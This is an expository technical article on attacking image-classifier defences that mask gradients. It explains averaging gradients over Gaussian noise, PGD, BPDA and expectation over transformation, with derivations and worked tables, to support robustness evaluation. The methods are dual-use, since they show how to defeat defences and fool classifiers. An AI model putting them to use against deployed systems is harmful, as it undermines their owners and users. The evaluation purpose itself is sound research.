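# Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise to attack defences that mask gradients

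## Adversarial examples, input gradients and gradient masking

Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise is a technique for attacking image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into classes. To fool a classifier, an attacker usually calculates a gradient, which shows in which direction to change each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the classifier harder to fool. To recover a usable direction, the attacker makes many copies of the picture, adds separate Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) to each, calculates the gradient for every copy and uses the average to change the picture.

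A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe, so evaluators need this technique. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got round thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers of almost all of them had already tested them against tailored attacks.

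### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each photograph is therefore a list of d = 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier takes these numbers, computes a probability for each class, and predicts the most probable one. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights.

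The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation finds which way to adjust them by running an image forward through the network, then working backwards from the loss and multiplying the derivatives of the network's operations.

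An attacker runs the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which consists of the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. A derivative is positive if slightly increasing that value would raise the loss, and negative if slightly decreasing it would. One forward pass and one backward pass give all d derivatives.

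### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes can work, in a way that also accounts for the form of later attacks. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each value may move by at most ε, the sum increases most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is εad, where a is the average absolute value of the weights and d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 these small changes add up to about 96a, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

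Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size a, moving each value up or down by ε at random typically shifts the sum by only ε times a times the square root of d, or about 1.7a. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images therefore did little to protect a network from adversarial examples. Their network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples without noise in training, and 86.2% or 90.4% with it, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, reduced the figure to 17.9%. Because noise alone is a poor attack, the averaging technique uses it only to select the points at which the attacker measures the gradient.

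The limit ε is the attack budget. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses this budget for CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all images altered this much. That objection matters more for deployed systems than for testing whether a defence is as robust at this budget as its authors claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for evaluators, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that per-pixel limits do not match real threats well, but think a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly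 also fail under more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. Ideally, it would count an input only if no change within the budget causes a misclassification, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. An attack instead searches for such a change and can miss one, so its result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. A defence can therefore get a high figure either because few adversarial examples exist or because it makes them hard for the attack to find.

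### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common. Write x for the original image, y for its correct class, L for the loss and x_t for the altered image after t steps. Each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

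Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negated loss. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

The sign function turns every positive derivative into +1 and every negative one into −1. Over a short distance, the loss is roughly a weighted sum of the input values, with the input gradient as the weights. By the argument about weighted sums, the best small step under a per-pixel limit therefore moves every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so a very small gradient is useful to the attacker if its signs are correct, and a large one is useless if they are wrong. A pixel whose derivative is exactly zero doesn't change.

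The projection clips the image to keep it within the allowed budget. Suppose a colour value starts at level 100, the step is 2 levels and the budget is 8. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection holds it there. Attackers also clip the image to the valid range of pixel values.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this, the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD does. Their experiments covered ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so they provide little evidence about networks whose design spoils the gradient.

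### Three ways to mask a gradient

A defence masks gradients when it makes input gradients missing or misleading while adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term "gradient masking" for models without useful gradients, such as a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image. It also observed that adversarial examples that work on a smooth version of such a model often fool the original model too, which anticipates the use of noise in attacks.

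*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the main study of the problem. It examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially. The study sorts the masking into three kinds.

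Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so the derivative is zero or undefined. Floating-point arithmetic can also shatter gradients unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports classifiers of ballot images that were so confident that rounding produced gradients of exactly zero. Changing the loss function avoided the problem.

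Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One of the nine defences randomly resized and zero-padded each image before classifying it. The gradient for one set of random choices can be a poor guide under the next set.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along this chain. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification. The paper dismissed attacks through the whole system as impractical because the chain is so long.

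Attack results often reveal gradient masking. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its authors' direct attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different network. An attacker who knows the network should never do worse than one who does not, so the gap suggested that the direct attack was flawed.

### Replacing a layer and averaging over randomness

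Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is one of two remedies from this line of work that have become standard. It runs the defended network unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that masks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the layer only cleans up the image, so that its output closely resembles its input, the attacker can often replace it with the identity function. BPDA works against shattered gradients, and also against vanishing or exploding gradients when the attacker can treat the whole chain of operations that causes them as a single layer.

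Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over the random choices that a defence makes. With n independent draws r₁ to rₙ of those choices, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x, y; r_j)$$

Averaging a modest number of gradients can be enough to overcome a defence that makes gradients stochastic. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step to attack stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off some of the network's internal values, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

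The table gives their results for all nine defences. A budget marked "RMS" limits the root-mean-square change over the whole image instead of the change to each value. For defences originally combined with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

| Defence | Test images and budget | Masking | Way round it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
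| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered | High-confidence examples made on the undefended network | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 RMS | Shattered, partly random | BPDA and EoT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Stochastic | EoT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Stochastic | EoT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
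| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 RMS | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None found | None needed | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None found | None needed | 15% |

Some new defences still mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One performed well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed when the attacker used substitute gradients on the backward pass.

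### Rugged loss surfaces

A gradient can also exist, be correct and still mislead. Consider a loss that depends on a single input value x:

$$L(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

On a graph this looks like a straight line with slope 1, because the ripple never moves it by more than 0.001. But the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. An attacker who follows its sign therefore moves the wrong way almost half the time, even though a move of 0.031 to the right would reliably raise the loss by about that much. Such a loss surface is rugged, meaning that its slope changes so sharply over tiny distances that the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points.

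Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the effect in a real network trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. They compared the change produced by a single gradient step with the change found by a many-step attack, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical directions. The average score was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, at 0.17 against 0.10, so they had not vanished. Instead, training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, and a small random step before the gradient step was enough to leave the sharply curved region.

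*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) found rugged loss surfaces in six published defences. Four inject randomness into the network. The other two are deterministic, and one of these is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. The paper presents ruggedness as a new form of gradient masking, although the 2018 definition of gradient shattering is broad enough to cover some of these cases. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or contain an optimisation loop, because no standard test handles them reliably. A deterministic network with a rugged loss surface can satisfy all three rules.

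EoT does not help against such a network, because with no random choices to average over, all n gradients are identical. Eustratiadis and colleagues point out that even for a randomised defence, EoT improves the estimate of the gradient at one point but gives no information about the points around it. BPDA may help if the attacker can identify the layer that causes the ruggedness and find a good substitute, which is harder when the ruggedness comes from every layer or from training itself.

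An attacker can counter gradient masking by adding Gaussian noise to m copies of the current image, backpropagating to the input at each copy and using the averaged gradient in the PGD step. This in effect climbs the smoothed loss, which is the expected loss under the noise, where narrow ripples largely cancel. Because the attacker adds the noise before the forward pass, they don't need a substitute layer or need to know what makes the loss rugged.

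Both averages derive from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which introduced EoT as a way to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. One was a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The transformations averaged over already included added noise, so some authors also use the name EoT for averaging over the attacker's own noise. The distinction matters in practice because an attack on a randomised defence with a rugged surface needs both averages, with n draws of the defence's randomness at each of the m noisy copies.

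Neither average corrects an error that is the same in every sample. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this to defend against attackers who see only a classifier's output scores. The defence adds a fixed bias to the objective that the attacker optimises, so averaging more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the biased direction.

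## The expectation over Gaussian noise and its gradient

The averaged gradient estimates an exact mathematical quantity, the gradient of the smoothed loss. For an image x, the smoothed loss is

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The formulas omit the correct class y because it stays fixed. The noise η is a list of d random numbers, one for each input value. N(0, σ²I) means that these numbers are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The expectation 𝔼 is the mean over all possible draws of the noise, so the smoothed loss at x is the classifier's average loss on noisy copies of x.

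### Smoothing as a convolution

The Gaussian density gives the relative likelihood of each possible list of noise values u:

$$p_\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared noise values. Writing the expectation as an integral and substituting z = x + u gives

$$L_\sigma(x)=\int L(x+u)\,p_\sigma(u)\,du=\int L(z)\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz=\int L(z)\,p_\sigma(x-z)\,dz$$

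The last step works because the density is the same for u and −u. The resulting integral is a convolution, which replaces the loss at x with a weighted average of the losses at all points z. The weight on each point falls with its distance from x.

For functions of one variable, convolution with a Gaussian of variance 2 is known as the Weierstrass transform. Eustratiadis and colleagues, whose attack takes its name from the transform, extend it to many variables and make the width adjustable. (Their paper gives the standard variance as √2, which is actually the standard deviation.)

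A convolution is at least as smooth as the smoother of the two functions convolved. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright, 2011) starts from this observation to handle functions with kinks. The Gaussian has derivatives of every order, so the smoothed loss does too, even if the original loss has kinks or jumps.

### Replacing the integral with samples

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic classifier, because the average of a neural network's loss over Gaussian noise has no usable formula. Numerical integration on a grid is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even a grid with only two noise levels per value would need 2³⁰⁷² evaluations of the network.

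Random sampling avoids the grid. The attacker draws m independent lists of noise, η₁ to η_m, and averages the resulting losses:

$$\hat L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(x+\eta_i)$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expectation equals the smoothed loss for any m. Its typical error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the loss under the noise. The number of pixels affects this error only through s.

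Eustratiadis and colleagues prove a bound on the error that also shrinks as m grows. The bound applies to the value of the smoothed loss, not to the gradient that the attacker follows. The proof also assumes that the network is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The k-winners-take-all defence breaks this assumption because its output jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

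### Moving the derivative inside the expectation

There are two ways to write the gradient of the smoothed loss. The attack uses the one that follows from the definition of a derivative. Let e_i be a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so that x + he_i is the image with its i-th value raised by h. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial L_\sigma}{\partial x_i}(x)
&=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{L_\sigma(x+he_i)-L_\sigma(x)}{h}\\
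&=\lim_{h\to 0}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+he_i+\eta)-L(x+\eta)}{h}\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{L(x+he_i+\eta)-L(x+\eta)}{h}\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}(x+\eta)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line inserts the definition of the smoothed loss, using the same noise in both terms. The third moves the limit inside the expectation, and the fourth recognises the limit as an ordinary derivative at the noisy copy. Collecting all d derivatives gives

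$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(x+\eta)\big]$$

Only the third line needs an assumption. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant K, the fraction in brackets is at most K in absolute value for every h, so the dominated convergence theorem allows exchanging the limit and the expectation. The usual image classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero, meet this condition when the loss is cross-entropy. The derivation doesn't use the Gaussian's shape, so the formula holds for any noise whose distribution doesn't depend on x.

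The attacker estimates the expectation with the averaged gradient:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L(x+\eta_i)$$

A program can compute the mean of the m losses and backpropagate from it to x, because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. If it instead averaged the noisy images before computing the loss, most of the noise would cancel, and the attacker would measure the gradient close to x, where it may be misleading.

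Duchi and colleagues use the same estimate to minimise convex functions, which have no separate valleys. An attacker maximises a neural network's loss, which is not convex, so their guarantees about reaching the best value do not carry over. The gradient formula still holds because its derivation never uses convexity. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used this formula to make adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

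### Differentiating the density instead

The other formula for the gradient needs no derivative of the loss at all. In the convolution, x appears only inside the Gaussian density, so it is enough to differentiate the density:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla L_\sigma(x)
&=\nabla_x\int L(z)\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz\\
&=\int L(z)\,\nabla_x p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz\\
&=\int L(z)\,\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,p_\sigma(z-x)\,dz\\
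&=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,L(x+\eta)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The third line applies the chain rule to the exponent, −‖z − x‖²/(2σ²), whose gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ². The fourth line substitutes η = z − x. Nesterov derived the gradient this way in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), and he and Vladimir Spokoiny published a journal version in 2017.

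Averaging ηL(x + η)/σ² over random draws gives the score-function estimator. The score is the gradient of a log-density, here (z − x)/σ². The estimator works because noise and loss are correlated. If raising a pixel value increases the loss, positive noise on that pixel tends to come with higher losses and negative noise with lower ones, so the product of noise and loss is positive on average.

In this basic form the estimate is very noisy. Suppose that a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 10% for every image near x. The loss is then always about 2.3 and the true gradient is zero. At σ = 0.05, however, each sample's estimate for a single pixel value has a standard deviation of 2.3/0.05 = 46. Subtracting the loss at x removes this error without changing the expectation, because the noise has mean zero. Comparing the losses at x + η and x − η also removes it:

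$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\big(L(x+\eta)-L(x)\big)\big]=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\big(L(x+\eta)-L(x-\eta)\big)\big]$$

Even the corrected versions use far less information per sample than backpropagation. For a linear loss with gradient a, backpropagation returns a exactly at every noisy copy, so one sample is enough. The two-sided score-function estimate measures only how much the loss changes along one random direction, and its expected squared error is (d + 1)‖a‖². For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker would have to average 3,073 such estimates, each requiring two forward passes, to bring the expected squared error down to the squared length of the gradient.

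Backpropagation takes little computation by comparison. Nesterov notes that a program can compute all the partial derivatives of a function with at most about four times the computation needed to evaluate the function. He also shows that, on convex problems, methods using only function values usually need up to d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) cites a similar factor to explain why neural-network training relies on gradients.

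An attacker who can backpropagate through the defended network therefore normally prefers the averaged gradient. Score-function estimates suit attackers who see only the network's outputs, or networks whose derivatives are useless everywhere. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, says that attacks that use only the network's outputs rely on the same comparisons of two function values.

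### Stein's lemma

Integration by parts turns one formula into the other. With a single input value, the derivative of the density is

$$p_\sigma'(t)=-\frac{t}{\sigma^2}\,p_\sigma(t)$$

so t p_σ(t) can be replaced with −σ² p_σ′(t):

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,L(x+\eta)\big]
&=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}t\,L(x+t)\,p_\sigma(t)\,dt\\
&=-\sigma^2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}L(x+t)\,p_\sigma'(t)\,dt\\
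&=-\sigma^2\Big[L(x+t)\,p_\sigma(t)\Big]_{-\infty}^{\infty}+\sigma^2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}L'(x+t)\,p_\sigma(t)\,dt\\
&=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[L'(x+\eta)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The bracketed term vanishes because the tails of the Gaussian shrink much faster than the loss can grow. Dividing by σ² then shows that the two formulas are equal. *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same steps for a general function.

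This result is called Stein's lemma, after the statistician Charles Stein. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) states it for any number of variables, provided both expectations exist. The proof extends to an image if we integrate by parts over the noise on one pixel value while holding the rest of the noise fixed, then average over the rest.

### Kinks, jumps and the range of pixel values

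A ReLU is continuous, but it has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The averaged-gradient formula still holds for functions with such kinks, for two reasons. First, Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink, so the derivative the software assigns there doesn't affect the expectation. Second, splitting the integration by parts at a kink adds two boundary terms, which cancel because the loss has the same value on both sides.

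At a jump the two values differ, so the terms don't cancel, and the average of the sampled gradients omits the jump's contribution however many samples the attacker takes. The score-function formula includes that contribution. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) states a version of Stein's lemma that holds even with jumps, but its generalised derivative represents each jump as an infinitely narrow spike, which backpropagation does not compute.

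The averaged-gradient formula holds only if integrating the loss's derivative along each pixel value recovers the loss. This excludes losses with jumps and a few exotic continuous functions that standard network layers do not produce. The score-function formula requires only that the loss grow slowly enough for the expectation to exist.

Both formulas also require the loss to be defined for every real input, a condition listed for Gaussian smoothing in lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. Noise can push pixel values outside their usual range of 0 to 1, though most networks will still process such an image. If the attacker clips the noisy copies to this range and takes the gradient at the clipped images, the average is no longer exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss. The discrepancy is largest for pixels close to black or white, which are clipped most often.

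### A worked example: the absolute value

The function L(x) = |x| takes one number as input and has one kink, at zero, where its slope changes from −1 to +1. The function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

With the averaged-gradient formula, each sample is the slope at x + η. It is +1 if η is above −x, which has probability Φ(x/σ), and otherwise −1. The expectation is therefore

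$$L_\sigma'(x)=\Phi(x/\sigma)-\big(1-\Phi(x/\sigma)\big)=2\,\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$$

The score-function formula uses the values of |x + η| instead. Splitting the integral at the kink, where t = −x, gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,|x+\eta|\big]
=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\int_{-x}^{\infty}t(x+t)\,p_\sigma(t)\,dt-\int_{-\infty}^{-x}t(x+t)\,p_\sigma(t)\,dt\right]$$

The first integral equals σ²Φ(x/σ). Over the whole line, the same integrand integrates to xE[η] + E[η²] = σ², so the second integral is σ²(1 − Φ(x/σ)). Subtracting the second integral from the first and dividing by σ² gives 2Φ(x/σ) − 1.

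At x = σ = 0.05, about 84% of the noisy copies stay to the right of the kink (Φ(1) = 0.841) and contribute +1. The other 16% cross it and contribute −1. The smoothed slope is therefore 0.683, while the slope of the original function is 1.

The smoothed function is x(2Φ(x/σ) − 1) + 2σφ(x/σ), where φ is the standard normal density. The table compares it with the original at σ = 0.05.

| x | Original value | Smoothed value | Original slope | Smoothed slope |
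|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.040 | Undefined | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.383 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1 | 0.683 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 1 | 0.954 |
| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1 | 0.997 |

Smoothing rounds off the kink and raises the bottom of the V by 0.040. For a function with Lipschitz constant K, Nesterov's general bound on the difference between the smoothed and original values is σK√d, which is 0.05 here. At a distance of 3σ from the kink, the two functions are almost identical.

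In the same example, the smoothed slope at x = 0 is zero, but every sampled gradient is either +1 or −1. Duchi and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of one sampled gradient is at most K², and |x| reaches that limit at x = 0. Averaging m independent samples divides the expected squared error by m.

### The exact gradient of a different function

Eustratiadis and colleagues call the averaged gradient the "true gradient", which is misleading. The true gradient at x is what ordinary backpropagation returns at x, except where software or rounding interferes. In the example above it is 1, not 0.683. The averaged gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is a different function. It is generally a biased estimate of the original gradient, and more samples do not remove that bias.

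The bias is useful to an attacker facing a rugged loss surface. The slope of the earlier example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), swings between −9 and 11. Smoothing with a noise scale of 0.001 makes the slope 1 to twenty decimal places, which is the overall slope the attacker wants to follow.

Nesterov also shows that the original and smoothed gradients differ by at most (σ/2)M(d + 3)^(3/2), where M is the greatest rate at which the original gradient changes. The rippled function has M = 100,000, so at σ = 0.001 the bound allows a difference of up to 400, although the actual difference never exceeds 10. On a rugged surface, the bound therefore does not guarantee that the two gradients are close, and an attack that needed them to be close would fail.

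PGD uses only the sign of each averaged derivative, and the sign of an unbiased estimate can be biased. For |x| at x = σ, the smoothed slope is positive, but a single noise sample gives a negative sign about 16% of the time.

A high smoothed loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack. It means that noisy copies of an image have a high loss on average, but an adversarial example has to fool the defended classifier without the added noise. The attacker therefore uses the smoothed loss to choose each step, then runs the defended classifier on the resulting image to check whether the image is misclassified.

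## The noise scale sigma and the number of samples

The attack adds two settings to ordinary PGD: the noise scale σ and the number of noisy copies m. The noise scale sets how much the loss is smoothed. If σ is too small, the smoothed loss stays as rugged as the original, while too large a σ averages over images unlike x and smooths away the slope that the attacker wants to follow. The number of copies determines how accurately the attacker estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss.

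### The smallest useful noise scale

A loss with one input value shows how much noise is enough:

$$L(x)=x+0.01\,\sin(1000\,x)$$

This function is again a line of slope 1 with a ripple added. The ripple is ten times taller and ten times wider than the one in the earlier sections, so the slope still swings between −9 and 11. One full wave is 2π/1000 wide, or about 0.0063.

Smoothing doesn't change the line, because the noise has mean zero. For a ripple sin(kx), the addition formula for sines gives

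$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(k(x+\eta))\big]=\sin(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(k\eta)]+\cos(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(k\eta)]=e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(kx)$$

The second expectation is zero by symmetry, and the first equals exp(−k²σ²/2) for Gaussian noise. The ripple therefore keeps its shape but loses height, and the smoothed slope is

$$L_\sigma'(x)=1+10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000\,x)$$

| σ | Swing of the slope around 1 | Range of the slope | Points where the sign is wrong |
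|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −9 to 11 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 6.07 | −5.07 to 7.07 | 45% |
| 0.002 | 1.35 | −0.35 to 2.35 | 24% |
| 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.89 to 1.11 | None |

A noise scale σ of 0.001 removes 39% of the swing but barely helps, because PGD uses only the sign of the slope. The sign is right everywhere once the swing falls below 1, which happens when σ exceeds √(2 ln 10)/1000, or about 0.00215, roughly a third of the ripple's wavelength.

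The σ needed to average out a ripple depends much more on the ripple's width than on its steepness. If the ripple's slope is R times as steep as the trend, σ must exceed √(2 ln R)/k. Raising R from 10 to 100 at the same width increases the required σ by only 41%, while making the ripple ten times wider with the same slopes increases it tenfold.

Evaluators have measured how fine the ruggedness can be in real networks, which have no single ripple of known width. For a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, along a random direction. The margin jumps between plateaus even though the whole plot covers a change of only 0.1% in the input.

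Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate this kind of check. They draw 100 points within a distance of 0.001 from an image and flag the network if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. The distance is measured over the whole image, so on CIFAR-10 a typical single value moves by less than 0.00002. The test flagged the k-winners-take-all network on all ten images tested. Very little noise would smooth out jumps this fine, but a network with fine jumps can also have broader ones.

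### When smoothing erases the slope

Smoothing leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged at any σ, so the example sets no upper limit on σ. The trends in real losses are curved, which we can model by replacing the line x with sin(10x)/10. This curve also has slope 1 at x = 0, but it peaks at x ≈ 0.157 and then falls. By the same formula with k = 10, smoothing multiplies its slope by exp(−(10σ)²/2).

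| σ | Share of the trend's slope that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 99.96% |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 95% |
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 1% |

Near x = 0, any σ between about 0.003 and 0.05 removes the ripple and keeps most of the trend. This range is wide because the ripple is a hundred times narrower than the trend. If the two had similar widths, no σ would remove the ripple and still keep most of the trend.

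The exact smoothed gradient would still point the right way at σ = 0.3, because shrinking the slope does not by itself change its sign. But the attacker only has an estimate, whose sampling error doesn't shrink with the slope. A weaker, broader trend in the loss can also reverse the sign. If we add a term −0.1x to the loss, the total slope at x = 0 is 0.9 without smoothing and −0.09 at σ = 0.3. The attacker would then move away from the nearby peak, and taking more samples would not correct the direction.

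*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), a paper on planning actions by gradient descent, has a general theorem about this flattening. The size of the smoothed gradient is at most a constant times a measure of the loss's overall size, divided by σ. For one input value and a loss that stays between −B and B, the limit is about 0.8B/σ. The trend sin(10x)/10 has B = 0.1, so its smoothed slope can't exceed 0.27 at σ = 0.3. The actual maximum is 0.011, so flattening can be much faster than the theorem guarantees.

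Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, put both sides of the trade-off into one formula. Their attack targets programs that score the quality of pictures. It averages gradients from models that the attacker has in order to fool one that the attacker cannot inspect. They bound the distance between the averaged gradient and the hidden model's gradient by approximately

$$\Big(M\sigma+\frac{C}{\sigma}\Big)\sqrt{d}$$

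Here M is the greatest rate at which the hidden model's gradient changes, and C is the largest difference between the outputs of the available models and the hidden one. As σ increases, Mσ grows because the noisy copies lie further from x, while C/σ shrinks because smoothing dampens the differences between the models. Their sum is smallest at σ = √(C/M).

The same argument works for a single network if we split its loss into a smooth trend and a ripple of height at most C. In the example, M = 10 and C = 0.01, so the formula gives σ = 0.032. Judging by the exact slopes, the best σ is about 0.005, where the error is close to 0.1%. The formula uses the ripple's height but not its width, so it gives a larger σ than a narrow ripple needs. Its proof also treats the average over m samples as the exact expectation, so the formula can't be used to choose m.

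### Sampling error

In the example with the straight line, each sampled slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000(x + η)). Once σ is well above the ripple's width, the samples cover all phases of the cosine about equally, so a single sampled slope has mean 1 and standard deviation 10/√2, or about 7.1. Raising σ from 0.003 to 0.03 leaves this spread unchanged, because each sample is still a slope of the original rugged loss. Only averaging reduces the spread, and the mean of m samples has standard deviation 7.1/√m.

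| m | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the wrong sign | Share of the ideal gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 47% | 6% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29% | 43% |
| 32 | 1.25 | 21% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2% | 95% |

The last column is for an image whose input values all behave like this one. If each sign is right with probability p, a small step raises the trend 2p − 1 times as much as a step with every sign right. Sixteen samples therefore give a poor estimate of the gradient but a useful attack step. PGD also draws new noise at every step, so some errors cancel during the attack.

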